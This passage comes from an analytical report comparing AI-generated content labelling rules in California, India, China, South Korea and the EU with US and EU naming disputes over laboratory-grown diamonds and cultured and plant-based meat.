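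The ministry also added requirements that, according to the law firm JSA (2026), go beyond disclosure to control misleading and harmful content. Services that offer tools for making or sharing synthetic content must try to prevent some of it, including false portrayals of an event, or of a person's words or conduct, that are likely to deceive. Other synthetic content must carry a label and, where feasible, permanent metadata.

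The boundary between banned content and content that only needs a label is hard to find. Content counts as synthetic only if people would probably take it for real, and such content will often deceive them. Nanda objects that realism is not the same as deception and worries about satire and artistic work. The rules also do not make clear whether a platform should judge a video with its label or without it. A platform might argue that a clear label prevents the deception, but the labelling duty applies only to content outside the banned class.

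Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content if either the answer or the check confirms it. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises this duty in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Nishith Desai Associates expects cautious platforms to label too much, until users stop noticing the labels. Platforms also now have three hours instead of 36 to act on an official removal order, and Nanda expects them to rely on automated tools that handle satire and context badly.

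### China: definite, possible and suspected AI content

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that AI generates or synthesises. They set no minimum for the machine's share of the work. Understanding how they treat editing requires reading them with China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generative techniques such as face-swapping and voice cloning.

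Under the two sets of rules, providers must mark the metadata of files that their systems generate or edit, which is close to an any-use test for the tools covered. The duty to add a label is narrower and applies to services that might confuse the public, such as writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes, along with other services that generate content or significantly change it. The labeling rule therefore combines the substantial-change and false-appearance tests, and the rules don't define "significantly" numerically.

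China did adopt a minimum label size. Under the national standard that accompanies the Measures, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

A provider may give a user an unlabelled copy on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, including private individuals, whom the EU's labelling duty does not cover.

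Platforms check uploads and add one of three notices. If the metadata contains a mark, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a label or other traces of AI, it can treat the content as suspected AI output and tell viewers so.

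The three notices give platforms a way to label files that have lost their marks, whereas California's Act lets platforms ignore such files. But the notices depend on the evidence of AI use, not on how much AI was used. A photograph with one AI edit and intact metadata can receive the definite notice, while a wholly synthetic video whose metadata someone has removed is only "suspected". An uploader who admits using AI still gets only the "possible" notice if the file has no mark. An unaltered photograph that resembles AI output may also be publicly labeled "suspected".

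### South Korea: a duty owed to the user of the AI service

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires businesses that offer generative AI, or products built on it, to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and to indicate that the output, including text, is AI-generated. A stricter duty applies to artificial sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them. For artistic and creative works, the business may choose a form of notice that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment, much as in the EU.

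The Act barely addresses blended work. Article 31 refers to output that AI "generated", with no separate category for altered content and no exception for correction or light editing. A proofreading tool built on a language model does technically generate the corrected text, but it would be odd to tell the writer of the essay (A) that AI had generated the essay.

The Act's definition of a user, someone who receives an AI product or service, has a larger effect. The science ministry's guidance treats people who use AI as a tool for their own work as users, not as AI businesses. A film company that makes scenes with someone else's video generator therefore does not have to tell cinema audiences that it used AI. The generator's operator must tell the film company, even though the company already knows.

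Under guidance from South Korea's science ministry, realistic output should carry a notice that people can see or hear. For output that nobody would mistake for reality, such as cartoons, a mark in the file is enough if the service also tells the user at least once that the output came from AI. Audiences may still benefit from that mark. The ministry promised businesses at least a year without fines while they adapt.

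### Where the laws disagree

The table shows the closest test for each law, with the EU for comparison.

| Law | Media | Who must act | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Images, audio, video | Providers now, large platforms from 2027, camera makers from 2028 | Substantial change, with a fixed list of minor edits |
| India | Images, audio, video | Services for making or sharing synthetic content, and large platforms | False appearance, with an exception for edits that preserve the substance |
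| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Providers, platforms and anyone who posts | Close to any use for marks; substantial change and false appearance for labels |
| South Korea | Text, images, audio, video | Businesses that offer AI products | Close to any use for generated output; false appearance for the stricter notice |
| EU | Text, images, audio, video | Providers and deployers | Substantial change for marks; false appearance for deepfakes; human responsibility as an exemption for text |

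The news article (B) needs no disclosure in California or India. In China, a newspaper that posts it would have to declare that AI drafted it, even though an editor checked the facts. In the EU, that check can remove the duty to disclose. In South Korea, the company behind the drafting tool must inform the reporter of the AI use, but the newspaper has no duty to inform its readers as long as it is only a user of the tool.

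The results for the novel (E) are similar, except that China has no equivalent of the EU's exclusion for ordinary fiction. A novelist who posts AI-drafted chapters on a Chinese fiction site has to declare them. If the novelist has heavily rewritten the chapters, they could argue that the chapters are no longer AI-generated, but the Measures set no threshold for how much rewriting is enough.

The rules conflict most over the photograph (C). California requires a mark no matter which passer-by was erased. In India, erasing an ordinary pedestrian is probably routine editing, but erasing the only counter-protester could misrepresent the event and put the picture in the class that services must try to block. An EU newspaper could publish that picture with a label. In China, the editing tool must mark the file, and the picture also needs a label if the change is significant and might confuse people.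 In South Korea, the outcome depends on whether an edited photograph counts as something that AI "generated".

California requires only a mark for the song (D), so listeners may learn about the AI voice only if a platform displays the record. India requires a label if the voice would pass for a real person's, and an invented singer's voice probably can. China requires a notice, either in the recording or on the player's screen, for synthetic voices that might confuse the public. In South Korea, the company that supplies the voice must inform the producer, who has no duty to tell the listeners.

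## What did the dispute over laboratory-grown diamonds settle?

A laboratory-grown diamond starts as a small diamond seed in a growth chamber, where carbon crystallises around it. The finished stone has essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as a mined diamond, whereas imitations such as moissanite and cubic zirconia only look like diamond. The dispute over what to call a laboratory-grown stone is therefore only about its origin. It doesn't raise the question that causes so much trouble in the AI laws, which is how much a process changed the substance of the thing being labelled.

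The most detailed rules are the US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), which advise jewellers on how to avoid deceiving customers. The Guides do not have the force of law, so if a seller ignores them, the FTC still has to prove that the seller's conduct was unfair or deceptive. The five commissioners approved the 2018 revision unanimously after a six-year review. The next review is not due until 2028, according to National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018).

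### A diamond by definition, but not by name

From 1956 the FTC defined a diamond as a "natural mineral", but in 2018 it deleted the word "natural". It reasoned that mined stones were the only ones on the market in 1956, and that laboratory-grown stones with the same properties are also diamonds. The remaining definition describes a diamond by its physical properties, as essentially pure carbon in a particular crystal system, with a hardness of 10, a specific gravity of about 3.52 and a refractive index of 2.42.

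The FTC kept a separate provision on gemstone names, under which a seller of laboratory-made diamonds should not call them just "diamonds" but should put a qualifier directly before the name and make it as conspicuous as the name. The recommended qualifiers are "laboratory-grown", "laboratory-created" and the manufacturer's name followed by "-created", though sellers can use other phrases that make it just as clear that the stone was not mined. Sara Yood, who heads the Jewelers Vigilance Committee (JVC), a US trade association, told National Jeweler that an unqualified "diamond" still means a natural one.

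These two provisions are consistent because the definition concerns what the stone is, while the naming rule concerns what a buyer will assume. A legislator could likewise accept that an AI-drafted book is a novel in every sense and still require a qualifier, because readers of a "novel" assume a human wrote it. The duty to disclose would then not depend on whether AI output is "really" writing or art.

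After the revision, FTC staff sent eight sellers warning letters that show how strictly the agency reads the rule. A disclosure on a "frequently asked questions" page or behind a vague link is too far from the word it explains. A hashtag such as #diamonds, or a web address containing the word, can itself be a misleading claim. One company described some stones on Instagram as "lab grown" and others as "cultured", and the staff worried that customers would think the "cultured" ones were mined. Google has the same worry about labelling only some photographs.

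### Why the choice of qualifier caused so much trouble

Growers wanted to call their stones "cultured", like pearls. One of them, Gemesis, argued that people only plant the seed and the carbon then crystallises on its own, much as a mollusc coats the nucleus a pearl farmer inserts. Opponents replied that pearls come from a living creature, while these diamonds come from a machine. Both descriptions are accurate, so the facts could not settle which comparison customers would draw.

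In 1964 the FTC stopped a company from describing its laboratory-made emeralds as "cultured", but it applied an old standard that protected even "the most ignorant and unsuspecting purchaser". In 2006 the Jewelers Vigilance Committee and ten other trade associations asked the agency to declare "cultured" deceptive for all laboratory-grown gemstones, and submitted three consumer surveys. The FTC (2008) refused. All three surveys had tested "cultured diamond" on its own, although the Guides already required sellers to add a further qualifier.

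The JVC later submitted a study by the polling company Harris that did test the combination. Respondents said whether a stone with a given description was "a natural product, or manufactured". The FTC's *Statement of Basis and Purpose*, which accompanied the revisions it proposed in 2016, reports these results:

| Description | Share who thought the stone was natural |
|---|---|
| Cultured diamond | 53% |
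| Laboratory-grown diamond | 19% |
| Laboratory-created cultured diamond | 13% |
| Laboratory-created diamond | 10% |
| Synthetic diamond | 10% |

The FTC concluded that "cultured" misleads by itself and that adding a qualifier corrects this. The second conclusion has stronger support, because the 53% figure behind the first is close to what guessing would produce on a question with two possible answers. It may therefore include people who didn't know what "cultured" meant as well as people who were sure it meant natural. The distinction hardly matters for a seller's duties, because a description that leaves buyers guessing has not disclosed anything.

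Although "laboratory-grown" is one of the recommended qualifiers, 19% of people misunderstood it, almost twice as many as misunderstood "laboratory-created". Perhaps "grown" suggests a natural origin to some of them. A small difference in wording can evidently affect how many people a label informs, even when both versions are true.

The JVC also predicted that salespeople would drop the awkward qualifier in conversation and say only "cultured." A survey of written terms cannot test that prediction. The FTC nevertheless relaxed its proposal in the final Guides. The proposal would have required the qualifier to immediately accompany "cultured," but sellers can now put the disclosure elsewhere in an advertisement if it is clear and conspicuous.

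As the table shows, the word "synthetic" discloses origin as well as any of the alternatives, but growers complained that it makes their stones sound fake. The FTC had evidence from as early as 1996 that consumers associate synthetic gemstones with imitations. Jeweller Magazine's *Drop 'synthetic' label for diamonds, says report* describes a six-country survey by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which also attributed some of the confusion to the word. A customer who reads "synthetic diamond" may therefore understand that the stone was not mined but wrongly conclude that it is not a diamond.

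In 2018 the FTC stopped recommending "synthetic" as a qualifier for laboratory-grown diamonds but did not prohibit it. According to *FTC Issues New Guides for Jewelry Industry*, an article in the trade magazine JCK, gemmologists and scientists commonly use the word, and the agency could not call it deceptive in every case. But a seller does mislead customers by using it to suggest that a competitor's laboratory-grown stone is not an actual diamond.

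JCK's *The FTC Is Really Into Surveys* points out that interested parties supplied all this evidence, that they can shape the questions and withhold inconvenient answers, and that the FTC mostly received headline figures without the full method. The agency also applied its standard unevenly. It declined to recommend "grown" or "created" alone as qualifiers because nobody had tested them, but cited no survey when it removed "natural" from the definition.

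### "Synthetic" returns in 2026

CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation, reopened the question of "synthetic" on 7 September 2026, when it backed the word as the term for laboratory-grown diamonds. IDEX Online's *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns* reports that the vote, at a congress in Vicenza, followed more than a year of debate and reversed the confederation's 2010 acceptance of "laboratory-grown". CIBJO's Blue Books influence the wording of laboratory reports, shop descriptions and disclosures in many countries, though they are not law.

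Dybis (2026) reports in *Diamond Producers Council Calls CIBJO's "Synthetic" Mandate "Biased and Deceptive"* that the council, which despite its name represents the laboratory-grown diamond trade, rejected the recommendation as "biased and deceptive". Diamond World's *Trade Calls for Local-Language Clarity on CIBJO's 'Synthetic' Recommendation* (2026) reports that others in the trade called for declarations in local languages and clearer certificates. Some industry groups now hope to influence how the FTC treats the stones, according to Bates (2026) in *After CIBJO, "Synthetic" Battle Moves to FTC*.

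Each side can cite the Harris study. Supporters of "synthetic" can say that fewer people mistook a "synthetic diamond" for a natural one than mistook a "laboratory-grown diamond" for one. Growers can answer that the study's question did not measure whether people took the stone for an imitation. The FTC had already noted in 2008 that international trade bodies may set standards for reasons other than preventing deception, and that one of them, the World Diamond Congress, consisted of members of the natural diamond industry.

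Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, considered the simpler case of advertisements with no qualifier. In one of several rulings on 13 May 2026, it examined two Google advertisements in which the jeweller Linjer offered "brilliant diamonds" without saying that they were laboratory-grown. The Natural Diamond Council and the London Diamond Bourse had complained. The ASA decided that consumers would take "diamond" alone to mean a natural stone, and that origin mattered to many of them, partly because the two kinds differ in future value. Linjer's references to "sustainable" jewellery and "ethically sourced" stones did not disclose the origin, although a well-informed shopper might have inferred it.

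The regulator relied on its own view of the average consumer rather than on a survey, and reached the same result as the FTC. It differed on wording, giving "synthetic" as its example of an adequate qualifier. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic agree that the seller must disclose a diamond's origin, but the trade has still not agreed on which word to use.

### Who may say "real"?

Mining companies have an interest in words that make laboratory-grown diamonds sound inferior. In 2021 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, considered a complaint from the grower Diamond Foundry against the Natural Diamond Council. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Natural Diamond Council Discontinue Certain Advertising Claims* (2021) quotes the advertising, which contrasted "a real diamond" with "a lab-grown diamond". The division found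 that the contrast suggested a physical or chemical difference that does not exist, and that consumers might confuse laboratory-grown diamonds with imitations. It recommended that the council stop implying that the stones are not real, and the council agreed to comply. The division also objected to claims about carbon emissions, scarcity and resale value that the council's evidence did not support.

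In a poll the council could have cited, most people who said that factory-made diamonds are not "real" meant that they are not natural. The Harris poll, which JCK reported in 2018, was done for the Diamond Producers Association, a mining industry group. It found that 68% of respondents said diamonds from a factory are not "real", while 16% said a laboratory-grown diamond is. Of those who said the stones were not real, 79% gave as a reason that they were not natural or came from a factory. The advertising division, however, feared that other people would understand "real" to mean "made of diamond".

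A word with two such meanings is a poor basis for disclosure. The FTC's solution restricts both sides. Growers should not describe their stones as "real", "genuine" or "natural", and nobody should use those words to suggest that a laboratory-grown diamond is not a diamond. A publisher who advertises "real journalism" or "authentic photographs" against AI-assisted rivals creates a similar ambiguity. Even if the AI-drafted news article (B) is accurate, readers may take "real journalism" to imply that it is false, when the phrase refers only to who wrote the sentences. "Written without AI" would be narrower and harder to misread.

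### Treated stones, filled stones and mixed metals

Since each laboratory-grown diamond has a single origin, the FTC's rules for altered and mixed goods are a closer match for blended work. People alter mined stones in many ways, and in three cases the FTC considers it unfair or deceptive not to disclose a treatment:

- The effect is not permanent.
- The stone needs special care afterwards.
- The treatment significantly affects the stone's value.

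The FTC added the third condition in 2000, after petitions from jewellery trade associations, by extending disclosure to permanent treatments that affect value, such as drilling a diamond with a laser to make a dark flaw less visible. In 2018 it added parallel rules for pearls, mainly because of dyeing. The duty applies to sellers at every level of the trade. Those who sell without showing the item in person, such as online sellers, should disclose the treatment in the description.

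These conditions amount to a substantial-change test that measures change by its consequences for the buyer, not by how much of the stone the treatment altered. A treated stone also keeps its name, so a seller can still call a laser-drilled diamond a diamond but has to disclose the drilling.

The condition about permanence is rarely relevant to content, but the other two are useful. "Special care" would cover a report whose references an AI system may have invented, because a careful reader has to check them before relying on them. The value condition would exempt the corrected essay (A) in most magazines, where the correction hardly affects what an editor would pay. It would require disclosure if the writer submitted the same essay in a language examination, because the correction removes most of its value as evidence of the writer's skill. For the photograph (C), the result depends on the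 use. A tourist office would probably pay as much for the picture with the passer-by removed, but a news agency would not knowingly pay for one with a counter-protester removed.

The value of content is harder to establish. Dealers know roughly what treated and untreated stones sell for, but there is no comparable price list for essays, and the value readers put on AI-assisted work depends partly on their opinion of AI. If they distrust it, even trivial assistance lowers the value and must be disclosed. As they get used to it, less has to be disclosed, even though writers have not changed their methods.

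The FTC goes further for composite stones, which combine gemstone material with a filler or binder. A typical example is a ruby filled with lead glass. Buyers did not learn that these stones needed special care, and Yood told JCK that people "would get the stones home and they would fall apart". The 2018 Guides say sellers should not call such a product a "ruby", a "treated ruby" or a "laboratory-created ruby". They can call it a "composite ruby", "hybrid ruby" or "manufactured ruby", but only if they clearly state that it lacks the characteristics of ruby and requires special care.

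The rule applies to "any amount" of filler, so it contains no share test. A little glass matters if it holds the stone together.

Excluding "treated ruby" also matters for AI because the phrase is not exactly false. Somebody did treat the ruby, but the word suggests a finished ruby with a small improvement. A publisher who labelled the AI-drafted novel (E) "AI-assisted" could understate the machine's part in the same way. If a rule lets publishers choose their own qualifier, it should therefore exclude flattering ones where they do not fit. The composite rule also requires the seller to state the practical difference, which a bare "AI" label does not do. For the article (B), the equivalent would be a note that AI drafted the text and an editor checked the facts.

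The Guides do contain something like a share test for metals, but the FTC has dropped part of it. Before 2018, sellers could not describe an alloy below 10 karats as "gold". They can now use the word for an alloy of any fineness if they give the karat figure equally prominently. The FTC had survey evidence that most consumers understand how the amount of gold affects an alloy's colour, durability and resale value. It kept fixed proportions for some established names, such as 925 parts per thousand for "sterling silver". For products with several precious metals, it advises sellers to list the metals in order of weight, so "Platinum + Silver" is misleading if the piece contains more silver.

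In effect, the FTC decided that disclosing the proportion of gold protects buyers better than a cut-off does. Disclosure works because a chemist can assay a ring and get the same figure as the manufacturer. No similar check exists for the novel (E), so a label reading "40% AI" would look more precise than it is.

Two smaller provisions on metals would transfer more easily. If a quality mark such as "14K" applies to only one part of a piece and would otherwise mislead, the seller should identify that part. The producer of the song (D) could likewise disclose an AI voice rather than an AI song. The FTC also lists parts that an assayer can ignore, including springs, screws and some clasps, much as California lists minor edits that need no mark.

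The agency was less sure about terms that describe who did the work. It declined to decide whether hand-cast jewellery counts as "handmade", or whether sellers can use the word for mass-produced pieces, because it lacked the evidence to base guidance on. "Handmade" is the nearest equivalent in the Guides to a reserved name such as "human-written", and the lack of guidance on it suggests that human labour is harder to define than carbon or gold.

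### Mixed parcels and the test of origin

A qualifier helps only if the seller knows the origin and discloses it honestly. Both are most doubtful for melee, the small diamonds that jewellers buy in parcels of hundreds or thousands. A laboratory report for each stone could cost more than the stone. A dishonest dealer can therefore mix laboratory-grown stones into a parcel of natural ones, and the jewellers who buy it may unknowingly sell them as natural.

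Screening machines can identify most natural diamonds. These stones usually contain nitrogen atoms that clustered together over a very long time deep in the earth, and the clusters affect how a stone absorbs ultraviolet light. Colourless laboratory-grown diamonds usually contain almost no nitrogen. The machine passes stones that show the natural absorption pattern and sets the others aside. Some natural diamonds also lack nitrogen, so a gemmologist has to examine the remaining stones more closely, for instance by looking at their growth patterns under strong ultraviolet light.

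This procedure works because a stone's origin leaves a trace inside it that a dealer cannot simply remove. Each stone in a mixed parcel is also either entirely natural or entirely laboratory-grown, so a laboratory can separate them again. Nobody could sort the novel (E) this way, even with a perfect detector, because many of its sentences have two authors. Human writing also has no equivalent of the nitrogen clusters, and the marks that AI systems add to text may not survive heavy rewriting. The photograph (C) is more like a diamond if it carries provenance metadata, but somebody can remove that metadata.

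Testing is not always necessary, though. The ASA did not need to test the diamonds in the Linjer case, because the company did not deny that they were laboratory-grown and promised to correct the advertisements. Most publishers also know whether they used AI, and an honest one can follow a disclosure rule that nobody can verify. But testing creates a risk that dishonest sellers will be caught, and without it only honest sellers bear the disadvantage of labelling.

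Even a neutral label could considerably lower a diamond's perceived value. When Harris asked which description people associated with the stone of highest retail value, 84% chose plain "diamonds", 10% chose "cultured diamond", and only 1% each chose "laboratory-grown diamond" and "synthetic diamond". The results can't show small differences between the last two, since most people chose the unqualified name. But they suggest that "laboratory-grown" avoids implying a fake without making the stone seem as valuable as a mined one. A novelist who discloses AI drafting may face the same loss, while a rival who doesn't disclose it can sell a similar book as "a novel".

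## What did the naming of cultured and plant-based meat turn on?

The dispute over meat names involves two products that have little in common. Cultured meat, which its makers usually call cultivated meat, consists of animal cells grown outside an animal. Plant-based meat contains no animal cells and imitates the taste, texture or shape of meat with ingredients such as soy or pea protein. Cultured meat resembles a laboratory-grown diamond, and plant-based meat resembles cubic zirconia. The comparison is loose, because a mass of cultured cells need not have the structure of a steak, but it shows why the two products call for different disclosures. A buyer may want to know how cultured meat was made and what plant-based meat contains.

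AI content includes both cases. The AI-drafted news article (B) is still an article. A synthetic picture of a protest that never happened is closer to an imitation, because it lacks the connection to a real event that people value in a news photograph.

### What the EU reserved

The EU put cultured and plant-based meat under one set of naming rules, which it added to a law on another subject. The Commission's proposal of December 2024 dealt with farmers' bargaining position and with marketing terms such as "fair", according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment department. The European Parliament added the meat names later. Its version of October 2025 would also have reserved "burger" and "sausage" for meat, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and talks with the member states' governments failed that December. Negotiators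 agreed on a narrower list on 5 March 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 560 votes to 75, as reported in Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs stronger farmer protections and curbs on plant-based 'meat' names* (2026).

The final text, Regulation 2026/1739 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), defines meat as the edible parts of an animal and reserves "meat" and 31 other terms for products derived from meat. Most of the terms are names of animals or their meat ("chicken", "beef") or of cuts ("sirloin", "wing"), but the list also includes "bacon", "steak" and "liver".

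From 2029 a company may not sell a "plant-based steak", however prominently it prints "plant-based", but it may still sell a "veggie burger". ProVeg, a group that promotes plant-based food, explains in *Europe restricts naming for plant-based products but preserves veggie burger and sausage* that the rule restricts the names of animals and cuts but not of formats, such as burgers. "Steak" fits that division badly, since cooks also use it for a thick slice of cauliflower. Aleph Farms, a cultivated meat company, objects that the ban confuses words for a substance with words for a format. It has hinted that it may not comply, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat now has a naming problem* (2026).

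There are exceptions for fish and for names that identify the animal a farm product comes from, which should protect "goat cheese". The Commission can also exempt products whose names have been in use so long that nobody misunderstands them, and "coconut meat" would be an obvious candidate.

Beef-flavoured crisps that contain no beef are a harder case. Defra has asked the Commission whether the ban covers them. Scottish Legal News' *EU labelling rules endanger steak and bacon crisps* reports that three members of Parliament have proposed an exemption for flavourings. On a crisp packet, "beef" describes a taste and few buyers expect meat, so a false-appearance test would probably allow the word, but a list of reserved words would prohibit it unless the list included an exception.

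For cultured meat, the Regulation goes further and bars the reserved terms from any food made from cell or tissue cultures, including those of plants and fungi. No company can yet sell cultured meat in the EU, though two applications are pending. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* points out that the EU's existing procedure for authorising novel foods already lets it prescribe a name for each product on approval. The legislature has therefore ruled out the most obvious names before anyone has assessed what buyers would understand by them.

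That could leave buyers less informed. Cultured chicken consists of chicken cells, and people allergic to chicken need to know that. GFI Europe's *Burger and sausage are saved* points out this risk and argues that meat names are crucial for understanding these products. GFI Europe advocates for alternative proteins, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point about allergies doesn't depend on that interest. The ban concerns what a food is called, so a warning elsewhere on the package may still be lawful, though the Regulation does not expressly provide for one.

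The naming rules apply from 19 August 2029. Companies can keep selling stock they made or imported before that date until 19 August 2032.

### Farmers' incomes or shoppers' mistakes?

The Regulation's recitals, the opening paragraphs that give its reasons, mention nutrition and informed choice. They also describe a vulnerable livestock sector whose high standards are "not always rewarded by the market". They cite no evidence that shoppers mistake plant-based food for meat, and Defra knows of no public consultation on this part of the law.

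The Journal quotes Céline Imart, the French member of Parliament and cereal farmer who sponsored the plan, describing it as protection against "a form of unfair competition". It also quotes Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, calling the argument about confusion "nonsense". Imart has also said that an escalope and a sausage are products of livestock, although the final list contains neither word.

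The ban on "plant-based steak" makes more sense as protection for farmers than as a way to inform consumers. The words "plant-based" would normally be enough to keep shoppers from expecting beef. But they wouldn't keep soy products from benefiting from steak's reputation, because a fully informed shopper could still choose the soy.

### The French ban that failed

The EU's highest court had rejected a very similar national ban less than two years before the Regulation. A 2020 French law banned the names of animal foods on foods containing vegetable protein, even with a qualifier such as "soya". Decrees in 2022 and 2024 set out the details. Protéines France, an association of vegetable-protein companies, challenged the decrees together with two vegetarian associations and the manufacturer Beyond Meat.

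The case depended on how EU food law assigns names. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) sets out that a food must carry its legal name if legislation prescribes one. Otherwise it carries a customary name, which consumers accept without explanation, or a descriptive name that makes its nature clear. If a manufacturer replaces an ingredient that consumers expect, the label must identify the substitute close to the product's name, with lower-case letters at least 75% as tall as the name's.

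The Court decided that this duty also applies when the manufacturer replaces the only expected ingredient, as in a soy steak. The Court of Justice of the European Union's official summary, *Case C-438/23* (2024), describes the result as a rebuttable presumption that a label that follows the rules protects consumers adequately, unless an authority proves that a particular seller's presentation misleads them. A member state cannot replace that case-by-case proof with a general ban, but it can create a legal name by attaching a specific expression to a specific food and setting conditions for its use.

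The French decrees also contained a share test, which set the maximum proportion of vegetable protein that an animal product could contain and still use certain names. The Court rejected these limits too, because they regulated names without creating legal names. It did not find percentages unworkable. France's highest administrative court annulled both decrees on 28 January 2025 (Conseil d'État, *Names such as "soy steaks" and "vegetable sausages" may be used*, 2025).

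The ruling limited what member states may do but left the EU's legislature free to reserve names. NOVA Consumer Lab still thinks the Regulation could be challenged, partly because it reserves "steak" without defining it. A product sold as "steak" will have to come from meat, but it could be any cut or thickness. Some reserved dairy names also lack definitions, but the law protected them long before the Court's ruling.

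A legislature that wanted to restrict the label "human-written" would face the same choice. It could forbid publishers to put the label on AI-drafted books, but readers would still have to guess what the label guarantees. Or it could define what the writer must have done, and it would then have to decide whether the second-language writer of the essay (A) met that definition.

### Adding to meat and replacing it

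Hybrid products, which combine meat with plant protein, are the closest equivalent to work shared by people and machines. When negotiators reached their deal in March, it was unclear what would happen to these products, according to Green Queen's *EU Bans 31 Meat Names on Plant-Based & Cultivated Products*. The final text answers this fairly clearly, without using a percentage.

A manufacturer can add other substances to a meat product if they are needed to make it and are not used to replace any part of the meat. Composite foods can also use the reserved names if meat is essential to them, either by quantity or because it characterises the food, and if nothing in them takes the place of meat. A chicken pie can keep its name even if it is mostly pastry and vegetables, because these are not substitutes for the chicken. Minced beef apparently can't be called "beef" if pea protein replaces a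 tenth of the meat.

As a result, the name "beef and pea burger" will probably be unlawful from 2029, even though it identifies both main ingredients. Manufacturers can lawfully use "hybrid burger", which is much less informative.

New amendments before Parliament's Agriculture Committee would prohibit that name too. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Terms including 'burger' and 'sausage' could be added to EU naming ban*, reports that the amendments would reserve "burger", "sausage" and "nugget" and define meat products as made "exclusively from meat", apart from substances needed for manufacture. The committee was due to vote in December. The table compares the likely results.

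| Name | Under the Regulation, from August 2029 | If the amendments pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Plant-based steak" | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| "Veggie burger" | Allowed | Not allowed |
| "Beef and pea burger", with pea protein in place of some beef | Probably not allowed | Not allowed |
| "Hybrid burger", with the same ingredients | Allowed | Not allowed |
| "Cultivated chicken" | Not allowed | Not allowed |
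| "Cultivated nugget" | Not reserved, but the product needs authorisation | Not allowed |

The distinction between adding and replacing is useful for content because it focuses on what the machine's part replaces. If a producer puts AI-generated strings behind a human singer, the singer is still there, whereas the AI voice in the song (D) replaces the singer. Likewise, an AI system that transcribes a reporter's interviews leaves the reporting and writing to the reporter, while the system behind the article (B) does the drafting.

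But the Regulation's test is why an ingredient was added, which is hard to check. The same starch can bind a sausage or stretch the meat in it, and a laboratory can detect the starch but not its purpose. A large amount suggests that it was added to stretch the meat. With AI there may be no such clue. A writer can ask a system for ten alternative phrasings to learn from them or to avoid writing the sentence, and the page will look the same either way.

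### The American approach

The United States has no comparable national ban. The Department of Agriculture approves labels for cultured meat and poultry before sale, and in June 2023 it cleared the first products, from Upside Foods and Good Meat, as "cell-cultivated chicken". That label puts a qualifier before an ordinary name, as "laboratory-grown diamond" does. The EU will prohibit this kind of name for cultured meat.

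State rules vary more. Missouri passed the first naming law in 2018, forbidding sellers to misrepresent a product as meat if it does not come from harvested livestock or poultry. Its agriculture department advised companies that a prominent statement next to the name, such as "made from plants" or "grown in a lab", would be enough to comply. A 2023 Texas law includes a similar requirement. Producers have challenged several state laws on free-speech grounds.

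Some states have gone beyond regulating names and banned the sale of cultured meat. Florida and Alabama did so in 2024. Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, with two-year bans in Indiana and Texas. The bans apply however the product is labeled, so they cannot be a remedy for confusing names.

### Do shoppers mistake one for the other?

Survey results on these names depend a good deal on what researchers ask. BEUC (2026) reports that around 70% of consumers accept meat names on products with a clear vegetarian or vegan label. That figure measures approval rather than confusion, so someone who approves of "veggie steak" in a questionnaire may still pick up the wrong packet in a hurry, and someone who dislikes the name may understand it.

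Jareb Gleckel tested consumers' understanding more directly in *Are Consumers Really Confused by Plant-Based Food Labels?* (2020). American participants were no more likely to think that a plant-based product came from an animal when its name included a word traditionally associated with animal products. Leaving out such words made participants less sure how the product would taste and how to use it. Banning such words may therefore remove information without preventing many mistakes.

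However, in a survey for the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, which represents American cattle producers, fewer than half of the respondents understood "plant-based beef" to mean an entirely vegan food. The sponsor benefits from that result, but it is plausible, because people who follow a "plant-based diet" often eat some meat, and "based" describes only what a thing mostly consists of. The result is also compatible with Gleckel's, because Gleckel compared names with and without animal words, whereas the survey asked about one ambiguous phrase. More respondents might have understood "vegan beef" correctly. The label "AI-assisted" is vague in the same way as "plant-based".

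The wording of the qualifier matters even more for cultured products. In 2020, William Hallman and William Hallman II tested seven names for seafood grown from fish cells on 3,186 American consumers. BlueNalu, a company that develops such seafood, funded the study. Names containing "cell" distinguished the product from wild and farmed fish better than "cultured" or "cultivated" alone. Fish farmers already culture fish, so those two words suggest a farm. "Cultured" caused similar confusion for diamonds because people associated the word with pearls.

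### Three per cent chicken

In May 2024 Huber's, a butcher in Singapore, began selling Good Meat 3, a shredded product that contains 3% cultivated chicken. The rest is mainly plant-based. Earlier versions contained far more chicken cells, which are expensive to grow.

The 3 in the name shows the proportion only to people who already know what it means, and anyone else could take it for a version number. People usually call the product "cultivated chicken", which identifies the source of the unusual ingredient but hides how little of it there is. "Plant-based" would accurately describe 97% of the contents but would mislead vegetarians about the 3% that is chicken, which matters most to them.

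No threshold solves this, because buyers care about different parts of the product. Someone who wants meat cares about the 97% that isn't chicken, and a vegetarian cares about the 3% that is. A share test of 10% would exempt the chicken from disclosure, so the vegetarian wouldn't be told about it. An any-use test would require the word "chicken", which could disappoint the meat eater. To inform both buyers, the package has to name the ingredient and give its amount.

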